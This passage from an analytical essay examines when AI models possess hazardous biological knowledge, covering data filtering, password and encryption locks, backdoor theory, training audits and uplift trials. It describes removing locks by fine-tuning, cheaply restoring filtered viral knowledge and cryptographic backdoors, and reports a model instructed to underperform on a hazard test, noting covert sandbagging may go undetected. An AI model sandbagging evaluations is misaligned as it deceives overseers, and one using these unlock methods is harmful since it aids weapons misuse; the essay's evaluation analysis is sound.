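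The probes are more relevant because they did not change Evo 2's weights. Wei and colleagues trained one to predict the measured effects of mutations in viral proteins. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with the measurements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was similar to the result from ESM 2, a protein model trained with viral data. The same kind of probe trained on Llama, a language model with no training on genetic sequences, reached about 0.10. Much of the probe's success therefore did not depend on Evo 2, and may have come from the 5,600 measurements used to train it. A second probe predicted how severe strains of influenza were in mice, with a correlation of up to 0.46 for Evo 2 and about 0.26 for Llama.

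Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge in training despite the filter. Its advantage over Llama is evidence that its weights contain something useful, although general principles that apply to all proteins could explain the advantage. They also say that the correlations are modest and that the model's abilities are not easy to misuse.

No version of Evo 2 was trained without the filter, so nobody can say how much the filter reduced its abilities. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison for protein models, which they trained from scratch with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones, or 36% as much, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%).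 On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally. Larger models can therefore work out some things about viruses from other proteins, but they gain much more from viral data.

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a second set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. None of these gains could have come from viral data. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. That lead is a reasonable estimate of what the viral data had contributed, though each model was trained only once, so chance may account for part of it.

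Fine-tuning on the viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but the sequences were public, so an attacker would not need to assemble an expensive document collection, as one might to attack a language model. The filter was therefore a weak safeguard, though it worked fairly well for producing a model that lacked the knowledge.

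### Counting what the system produces or where the knowledge came from

On one view, a model possesses whatever the whole system can produce at the chosen level of effort, including what it infers and what it looks up. A hazardous procedure is equally useful to the person who receives it whether the model memorized it, deduced it or found it on a website. This view suits decisions about danger thresholds. Wallace and colleagues followed it when they tested gpt-oss with web browsing and compared it with rival models that could also browse. If a developer releases a model with a search tool, or expects others to add one, a test without search would underestimate the danger.

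The view is too broad as an account of what is in the weights. It implies that any model that reads competently possesses the knowledge in every document someone might show it, and that filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model often possess the same knowledge.

The other view counts knowledge as possessed only if it came from training on the hazardous content. This view suits claims about what filtering or unlearning did. If a developer says that a model never learned from a set of documents, auditors can check the claim against training records and an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The model's ability to deduce one of the facts from a textbook doesn't refute this claim, though it would refute the stronger claim that nothing in the weights reveals the fact.

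The weakness of this view is that it can excuse a dangerous model. Suppose a filtered model is good enough at chemistry to devise a hazardous procedure that none of its training documents described. The developer could truthfully report that the model learned nothing from hazardous documents, but that should not reassure a regulator. This matters more as models get better at reasoning, because they can derive more from the same permitted text.

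The extraction definition of possession falls between the two views. It excludes an answer that the user put in the prompt, but it can include one that the model deduced, because the supporting knowledge and the ability to combine it came from the weights. The usual comparison is with a model that never learned the answer, which doesn't work here because the filtered model never learned it either. The evaluator has to compare the filtered model with one that also lacks the supporting knowledge. In the invented town, that would be a model that had never learned where Mill Lane or the Old Mint is.

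## Content locked by a password or encryption

A user can add a password to the prompt, just as they can add the abstract of a biology paper, but the password contains nothing about the hazardous subject. If a model states a hazardous fact only when the prompt includes a certain password, the fact can't have come from the password alone. Encrypted content may not be recoverable from the weights alone either, because it is unreadable without its key, so whether the model possesses it depends largely on where the key is.

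### Where the key is

Sometimes the weights contain both the encrypted content and the key. Anyone with the weights can then read the content without outside information if they have the skill and computing time to find the key. As with other content that is hard to reach, the model possesses it if an extractor can recover it within the budget.

In many research models the key is text in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such a lock in *SudoLM* so that licensed doctors, for example, could get medical information that the model refuses to give the public. They trained the model to prefer a detailed answer when a medical question came with a key of ten random tokens, and a refusal when it came without the key. With an illustrative vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 2^150 possible keys, so nobody will guess the right one.

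An attacker doesn't need to guess the key, though, because it encrypts nothing. The model has only learned to check for the key before answering, and the medical knowledge is in the weights in usable form. Liu and colleagues themselves count the restricted material as part of the model's knowledge. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that all locks of this kind are vulnerable because an attacker can fine-tune the model to answer without the check. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations was enough to unlock the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues.

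El Feghali and colleagues propose a lock whose key stays with a third party. The developer publishes all the weights of a "tiered" model but gives the key only to authorized users. The key lists swaps of attention heads and neurons between layers, which rearrange about 5% of the weights. The researchers taught a model with 180 million weights 400 invented biographies while its weights were rearranged. The model recalled all 400 with the key and none without it.

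A company that runs a model on its own servers can also keep the key there. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a version where the service, not the user, gives the model the user's access level. The paper calls this "access control, not cryptographic secrecy of content". It assumes the attacker can send any prompt but doesn't control the server's secret, so the protection may not hold against someone who steals the whole system.

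The developer may also have destroyed the key, in which case nobody can read the content without breaking the encryption.

If a user pastes in an encrypted document and its key, the model may be able to decrypt it, but the weights supply only the ability to decrypt. A model that never learned the subject could do this just as well, as could ordinary decryption software. The result is therefore no evidence that the model possesses the content.

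### Locking one bit with one bit

Encryption can remove all information about a fact from the weights. In a small invented example, a hazardous fact F is either 0 or 1, with both equally likely beforehand. The developer tosses a fair coin to get a key bit K and keeps K outside the model. The only trace of F in the weights is a bit C, which is 0 if F and K are the same and 1 if they differ.

If F is 0, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, depending on the coin. The same is true if F is 1. Seeing C therefore doesn't change the odds on F at all:

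I(C; F) = 0

C alone contains no information about F, so no amount of computing power can recover F from it. But C and K together carry the full bit, so anyone who has both knows F for certain. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, the developer has removed the fact from the weights. That is correct about the weights, but a developer who has kept K still has the fact, because K can be combined with C.

The method needs a fresh key bit for every bit of content. If the developer reused K for another fact, the two stored bits would differ exactly when the facts differ, so anyone with the weights could tell whether the facts match. Hiding a long text this way takes a key as long as the text, and most encryption uses a short key instead.

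### Locking 30,000 bits with 128

Now suppose the weights contain a hazardous text with 30,000 bits of entropy, encrypted with a random 128-bit key that isn't in the weights (these numbers are also invented). Let M be the text, C the encrypted version and K the key. Someone who has both C and K can work out M exactly, so the only uncertainty about M that C leaves is uncertainty about the key:

H(M | C) ≤ H(K | C) + H(M | C, K) ≤ 128 + 0

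I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C) ≥ 30,000 − 128 = 29,872

The weights therefore contain at least 29,872 bits of Shannon information about the text. A reader with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep only the ones that produce sensible text. Nobody can do this in practice, because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

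Xu and colleagues use intercepted military messages to make the same point. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decipher them. A reader who has the key and can run the decryption gets close to 30,000 bits of usable information, but a reader without the key gets close to zero if the encryption is sound.

The key has only 128 bits, so it can't be the source of those 30,000, nearly all of which come from the weights. This is the important difference from the one-bit example, where the key holder contributes as much as the weights do, and one could equally say that the weights unlock a fact held by the key holder.

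| Where the key is | Shannon information in the weights | Can someone without the key extract the content? | Can someone with the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | All of the content | Yes, if they can find the key there | Yes |
| In the prompt, as a password the model checks for | All that the model learned | Yes, usually by fine-tuning | Yes |
| With a third party, one key bit per bit of content | None | No | Yes |
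| With a third party, 128 key bits for 30,000 bits of content | At least 29,872 bits | No | Yes |
| Destroyed, 128 key bits for 30,000 bits of content | At least 29,872 bits | No | Nobody has it |
| With the user, who also supplies the encrypted text | None | No | Yes, but not from the weights |

Under a definition based on ordinary behavior, none of these models possesses the content unless everyday users have the key. Under the extraction definition, possession depends on whether the evaluator is allowed to use the key.

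Fine-tuning can get past a password check but cannot break sound encryption, and a result from Donoway and colleagues helps explain why. They consider a learner that has narrowed a task to m possible rules and then sees an example that fits only one of them. The example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule but adds no more bits to the EDL than its answer contains. A password-locked model resembles a learner choosing between two rules, answering well and answering badly, so one good demonstration may be enough to unlock it.

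Encryption allows 2^128 possible rules, one for each key. An ideal learner could identify the key from a little more than 128 bits of the decrypted text and then read the rest. Ordinary training cannot practically search that many keys. The model would memorize the passages in the training examples and do no better on the remaining passages than a model that had never learned the text. The fine-tuning test would therefore find nothing, even though at least 29,872 bits were in the weights.

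### A lock that resists fine-tuning

Password-locked content is a problem for the retraining test that Deeb and Roger designed for unlearning. Suppose an unlearning method makes a model withhold hazardous facts unless the prompt contains a password, and an attacker with the weights can't get around the password by fine-tuning. An evaluator who retrains the model on some of the facts will recover none of the others and conclude that they are gone, even though the model would still state them if given the password.

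If a developer used the same method without adding a password, and retraining again recovered nothing, the evaluator couldn't take that as evidence that the facts had been removed. Retraining would already have recovered nothing from the password-locked model, which still had them.

Deeb and Roger say only that their test is stricter than earlier tests, not that it guarantees removal. They argue that the methods available in 2024 didn't resist fine-tuning well enough to defeat the test. RepNoise failed once they tried enough learning rates, and they note that TAR fails against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights. Their argument is a reasonable defense of results on those methods, but it doesn't cover later ones.

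El Feghali and colleagues report that their tiered models resist extraction by fine-tuning, which they attribute to the key acting on the weights rather than the prompt. If they are right, retraining the published version on 300 of the biographies would probably not bring back the other 100, although the key would restore all of them. It is too early to rely on this result, because their models have at most 650 million weights and learned the biographies through fine-tuning. Stronger locks are possible in principle, using cryptographic constructions such as those in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024).

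### Kaneko's result on locks installed through examples

Many locks in the research literature come from ordinary training on labeled examples, some with the password and some without. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proves a limit on how strong such a lock can be. The paper is about backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers. A password lock has the same structure, with the password as the trigger.

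Let V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The installer has a sample S of inputs labeled with V. A training program turns S into a model, and a simple check B reports whether the hidden behavior occurs on a given input. Now consider

h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

This procedure takes labeled examples and returns a guess at V(x). If the lock works, the hidden behavior occurs on nearly all triggers and almost nothing else, so the guess is nearly always right. Anyone who installs a working lock this way has therefore also built a program that learns the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same program and learn the rule about as accurately. It follows that if no efficient program can learn a rule from examples, nobody can install it this way.

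The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The rule affects training only through the labels. The starting weights, settings and random numbers don't depend on it.
- The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the lock has to work.
- The defender can see the weights and everything else needed to run the model, including any hidden instructions in the prompt, and knows the training procedure.
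- The model checks for the trigger itself, without consulting an outside server.
- The defender has labeled examples from that same distribution, at least as many as the installer used.

A separate theorem covers defenders who use their own learning program. It also assumes that the program can represent the rule and learn rules of that kind efficiently.

Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number at a secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the installer's models followed the rule on 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule multiplied each number by a secret coefficient, added the results, and tested the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024. On this rule,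 both the installer's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy, the level of chance. The installer's models still fit 82–87% of their training examples, so they had memorized many of them without learning the rule.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko explicitly distinguishes from detecting a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the behavior. The difference matters a great deal for possession, because an evaluator who suspects a lock usually has no examples of prompts that open it. If the lock has one fixed password, every such example contains the password, and the evaluator could just type it in. The rule "contains these ten tokens" is easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess without them. The result therefore doesn't remove the objection to the retraining test.

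One experiment comes closer to an evaluator's position. The trigger was a text containing every string in a secret set of up to ten, and the defender ran a search program on the installed model to find likely triggers. With up to eight strings, the search produced good enough examples to reconstruct the rule, though sets of three or more generally required more examples. With ten strings, most attempts did not succeed within 10,000 examples. But the program searched for inputs that made the model produce one particular sentence, which Kaneko had chosen in advance. An evaluator looking for unknown hazardous content wouldn't know what response to search for.

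The result also doesn't apply to tiered models as the public receives them. Their key affects training through the arrangement of the weights as well as the labels, and people who download the model don't have the key.

### Whether to count content when someone else has the key

A random 128-bit key contains none of the answers in a 30,000-bit text, so supplying it doesn't teach the model anything about the subject. An evaluator can therefore allow the use of the key without confusing elicitation with teaching. The evaluator still has to decide whether to assume that the relevant people will have the key.

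The best reason to count locked content as possessed is that keys leak easily. A 128-bit key is 32 hexadecimal characters and fits in a text message, while a thief would have to move a very large file to steal the weights. With open weights, the leak would also be permanent, and everyone who had downloaded the model could unlock the content once the key became public.

On the other side, encrypted storage is a normal way to keep sensitive material, and treating it as disclosure would remove a developer's incentive to guard the key well. Someone trusted with the key may also be trusted with the original document, and would then gain nothing by getting it from the model. That argument is weaker for skills. El Feghali and colleagues also used a key to lock a model's ability in Spanish, and no document would give its reader the same ability.

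When testing against a danger threshold, the evaluator should use the key and record the result as applying to everyone who has the key or could plausibly get it. A developer that keeps both the weights and the key on its own servers can reasonably argue that this group excludes the public. That is much harder to argue for published weights, because the key would have to stay secret for as long as anyone kept a copy of the model. It is more cautious to treat the locked content as released along with the weights.

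Where the key is kept matters less for a claim of unlearning. A developer that encrypts a long text with a short key is wrong to say it has removed the text from the weights, even if it has destroyed the key. It could truthfully say that nobody can currently read the text, but that depends on the encryption staying unbroken and on nobody having kept a copy of the key. No test of the weights can establish that every copy of the key is gone.

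If the developer has announced the lock, the evaluator can ask for the key. That may not be enough, since tiered models can have several keys that open successive levels, and the developer could hand over one and withhold another.

### Training records in place of a test

When testing can't rule out an undisclosed lock, the evaluator can look at how the developer made the model. If a complete record of the training data contains neither the hazardous content nor an encrypted copy of it, the weights can hold the content only if the developer put it there by some other route, or if the model can derive it. A keyword filter isn't enough for this check, because an encrypted document looks like random characters and a search for virology terms would miss it.

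The record also has to match the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss how a company that trains a model for a customer could prove that it ran an agreed training program correctly. The proof has to cover the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest company could hide a mechanism by choosing them. The customer could supply the numbers, the company could prove that it drew them fairly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

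These proofs have serious limits. Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. The methods are also better suited to checking a company that only provides computing power and follows someone else's program. A developer that designs its own training is harder to check, because an auditor would have to judge whether the design itself creates a lock.

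A cheaper check is to rerun parts of the training. For example, if a developer saved the weights at regular intervals, dividing training into 100 stretches, an auditor could rerun 20 of them chosen at random. If the developer had tampered with only one stretch, the audit would have a 20% chance of including it. Even then, small numerical differences between computers could mask the change, because 30,000 bits spread evenly over a model with 7 billion weights come to only about one bit per 230,000 weights.

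Some locks would be easier to find in the records. El Feghali and colleagues say that nobody can add their lock to a finished model, because rearranging the weights would destroy what the model had learned. The developer has to train both arrangements of the weights from the start, and this should be visible in the training program.

Further training may not break every hidden lock, so an evaluator may still need the records. Goldwasser and colleagues found that one of their backdoor constructions still works after further training.

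How much of this evidence to demand depends on the developer. Most developers have no obvious reason to hide hazardous content in a model, so a retraining test and a credible account of the training data are probably enough. An anonymous publisher can't give a credible account, so an evaluator who recovers nothing from its model can report only that attempts without a key failed.

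## From possessed knowledge to measured uplift

Evaluators who have established that a model possesses hazardous knowledge still don't know how much more dangerous it makes anyone. To find that out, they have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. For a given person and a given harmful task, uplift is

U = P(success | model and other resources) − P(success | other resources alone)

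The other resources are whatever the person could use anyway, such as the internet, books, colleagues and other AI models. They have to be the same in both terms. The table gives four invented cases.

| Invented case | Chance without the model | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights contain the facts, and so does any university library | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| The model never learned the facts, but can search and reason | 4% | 9% | 5 points |
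| The weights contain facts found nowhere else, and the person can't do laboratory work | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| The same model, with a trained biologist | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The first row is like the library fact, which the model possessed but which gave no uplift. The model in the second row doesn't possess the facts, but it can find scattered papers, work out what follows from them, and explain the result to someone who couldn't have done so alone. The last two rows involve the same weights but very different uplift, because the users differ. Uplift can be negative if a model's bad advice leads someone into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

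Researchers often report the ratio of the two chances instead of the difference, which can be misleading if the starting chance isn't given. A 1.4-fold increase adds 4 percentage points to a 10% chance and 20 percentage points to a 50% chance.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

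The participants attempted five tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used a model.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). By the formula, the uplift was −1.4 points, but a difference that small could easily be chance, since two more successes would have given the model group the higher rate.

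So few people finished that the trial couldn't reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a smaller one.

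Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. Given the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74, a moderate handicap, and 2.62, a large benefit (the 95% credible interval). The probability of any benefit was 85.5%. Because the researchers chose this analysis afterwards, it deserves less weight than the main comparison,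 though it makes better use of the data.

The trial doesn't show what later models can do. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and much stronger models have come out since. The trial also didn't cover experts, who can tell when an answer is wrong and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk, or what a model could do with better software built around it. The trial also left out obstacles real attackers would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

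No randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### What hands-on skill explains

Someone can know every step of a procedure and still be unable to carry it out. A protocol may include instructions to keep the cells free of contamination and check that they look healthy, but a beginner has to learn the hand movements and how to recognize a healthy cell by sight. Biologists call this tacit knowledge and usually learn it by working next to someone who has it. A model that communicates mainly in text can't easily teach it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

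Hands-on skill is only part of the explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without models succeeded at it. DNA assembly went much worse than expected. It also required correct information about which fragments and reagents to use, which the models often got wrong. People with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

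The result may not hold for later models. Some participants failed because they lacked accurate answers or didn't know how to get them, and a later model could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's technique. If poor manual technique had been the only obstacle, better models might not change much.

### How written tests mislead in both directions

A model's score on a written knowledge test can greatly overstate how much the model helps a novice. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory problems. In earlier research, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on that test. Novices who had access to models of about that standard for eight weeks were no more likely to finish the core tasks than novices without them.

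Part of the gap comes from the physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with models of the same generation, but on written and computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without models were available for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three.

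The comparison with experts somewhat overstates the novices' relative performance, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small: ten people without a science background did most of the written problems, alternating between working with and without the models, and 47 others with programming experience typically did one long task each. Even so, these limitations can't easily account for such a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests, based on the two studies together, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

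A written test can also understate the danger. In most such tests, the model's first answer to each question is graded, while a real user can spend hours comparing different models' answers and asking what went wrong. A model that lacks the facts but can use documents or a search tool also scores low on a test of recall.

Poor use of the models also limits measured uplift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so some novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer. Measured uplift could therefore rise as people get better at using models, even if the weights don't change.

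Some automated tests contain both kinds of error. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a DNA-design test whose grading may reject approaches that would work and pass ones that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

### Anthropic's thresholds and the version it tests

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind. A well-resourced team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

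Anthropic's June 2026 system card covers Claude Mythos 5, which the company released to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Much of the testing used a "helpful-only" version, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards that make a model decline harmful requests. The company treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models.

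The human tests behind these judgments were small. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. In another, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours designing a defense against an imagined crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

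This is evidence that the model can substitute for a specialist, which is closer to the CB-2 criterion than uplift as the formula defines it. It doesn't measure that uplift, because every team had the model. The September exercise repeated the comparison with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, and the specialists did slightly better. With so few teams, the change could easily be due to who took part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much the CB-2 judgment depends on labor-intensive tests of this kind.

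In September, Anthropic again treated the model as CB-1, not CB-2. Experts rated its help on a scale from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could supply. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0. Each score includes a comparison with other resources, but that comparison is based on the expert's opinion rather than a control group.

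The September card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. It states in one sentence that all the evaluations used the final model, but its detailed account describes an earlier helpful-only version for the tests where refusals would have lowered the scores. The detailed account is more believable because it gives a reason for using the earlier version.

A model can give uplift and still fall below CB-2. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. Under the formula, that is positive uplift for some of the most worrying users. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi criticizes the threshold on this point, arguing that Anthropic made it harder to cross by replacing significant help to attackers with substitution for world-leading specialists. That seems to be a correct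 reading of the two wordings. The new wording is defensible only if a shortage of top specialists is what stops such teams, and none of these tests examined that.

### Refusals that count as correct answers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate by a different method. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns whether a model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. The company suspects that laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and fixing failed experiments, is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it ran four written tests of those subjects. Astra refused many of the questions. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

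| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | OpenAI's expert-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the result of only the tacit knowledge test. On 60 questions, those scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting all 16 refusals as knowledge is generous, since the model would probably have got some wrong. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tested Astra for OpenAI, left refused questions out instead. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold. The method assumes that the model knows the refused questions about as well as the ones it answers.

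As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, and it says laboratory studies might change its conclusion. That is a fair description of the evidence, because a written question about tacit knowledge tests whether a model can describe a skill, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a description may not be enough.

For the more demanding Critical threshold, OpenAI also reports scores from a helpful-only version. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, that version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, both below the threshold of 0.60. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain the low scores on this test.

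Neither method catches a model that answers wrongly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the wrong answers didn't look like refusals. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it underperformed covertly. The result shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but not that it tends to do so uninstructed. Still, it means that removing refusals doesn't guarantee that an evaluation measures all the knowledge a model has.

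### Where the safeguards come in

Anthropic and OpenAI both count knowledge that a model refuses to share as part of its capability when they compare the model with a threshold. Anthropic does so mainly by testing a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI mainly by correcting the score for refusals. Both consider safeguards only afterwards, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

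The public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 has classifiers that flag dangerous biology, and the application normally passes flagged requests to a less capable model. Vetted researchers can apply for fuller access. With these measures in place, Anthropic judges the risk from novel weapons to be low, though higher than for any previous model. But it says a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. The classifiers don't protect against theft, because the thief would run the model without them.

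Testing a model as deployed is still worthwhile, because it is the only way to find out what the public can get from it today. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. These were self-reports about models from 2025, and newer safeguards may work better. But a developer who tests only the deployed version can't say what would happen if the safeguards failed.

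### Whether possession matters once uplift is known

One could argue that a good measurement of uplift makes it unnecessary to ask whether a model possesses hazardous knowledge. A fact that stays in a file of weights hurts nobody. If regulators treated possession as a harm in itself, developers would have to remove ordinary biology that students and doctors use, and attackers would lose nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. A model can also provide uplift without possessing the knowledge, by searching and reasoning.

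The argument on the other side is that people measure uplift under particular conditions, and the conditions can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives attackers an uplift of 0.2 points with its safeguards working and 4 points without them, and that there is a 10% chance that the weights leak. The expected uplift is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.58 points

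More than two thirds of this comes from the leak. An evaluator who tested only the deployed model would have reported 0.2 and missed most of the risk. Knowing that the model possesses hazardous content and only declines to share it would have given the evaluator a reason to run the second measurement.

That part of the argument is much weaker once the evaluator has measured uplift with the safeguards off. The remaining reason to test for possession is timing. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and the models were already old when the results came out in February 2026. Evaluators can test for possession in days, before a release, and use the result to decide which models need a trial with people. They can also keep the result on file, because a model that knows a procedure thoroughly may do little for a novice who has to carry it out by hand, and considerably more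 for the same novice with access to an automated laboratory.
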